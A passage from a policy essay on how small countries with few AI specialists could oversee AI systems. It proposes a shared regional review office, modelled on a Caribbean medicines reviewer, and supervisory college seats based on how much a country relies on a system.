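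Many regulators lack the staff to take part in these mechanisms. Even in the EU, many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act. A country with two AI specialists cannot run its own tests or attend a supervisory college for every large developer.

Small countries have partly solved this problem for medicines by sharing a reviewer. Since 2016, a joint Caribbean office has reviewed medicines for countries in the region, relying heavily on approvals from larger regulators such as the American and European ones. It mostly checks that the product is the same one those regulators approved and that it suits local conditions. A similar office for AI could read British or European test reports on behalf of fifteen health ministries and spend its own time checking that systems work with local dialects and hospital equipment. Its judgments would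 depend on foreign testers, but a ministry with no testers would otherwise have only the seller's claims to rely on.

Supervisory colleges in banking can also leave out small countries. A college usually invites the countries that matter most to the bank, and a branch that holds a third of a small country's savings may be a tiny part of the bank's business. An AI college that chose members by sales would have the same problem. A developer might earn almost nothing in Rwanda even if most of the country's clinics used its model. Seats should therefore also depend on how much a country relies on the system, and neighbouring countries could share a seat.
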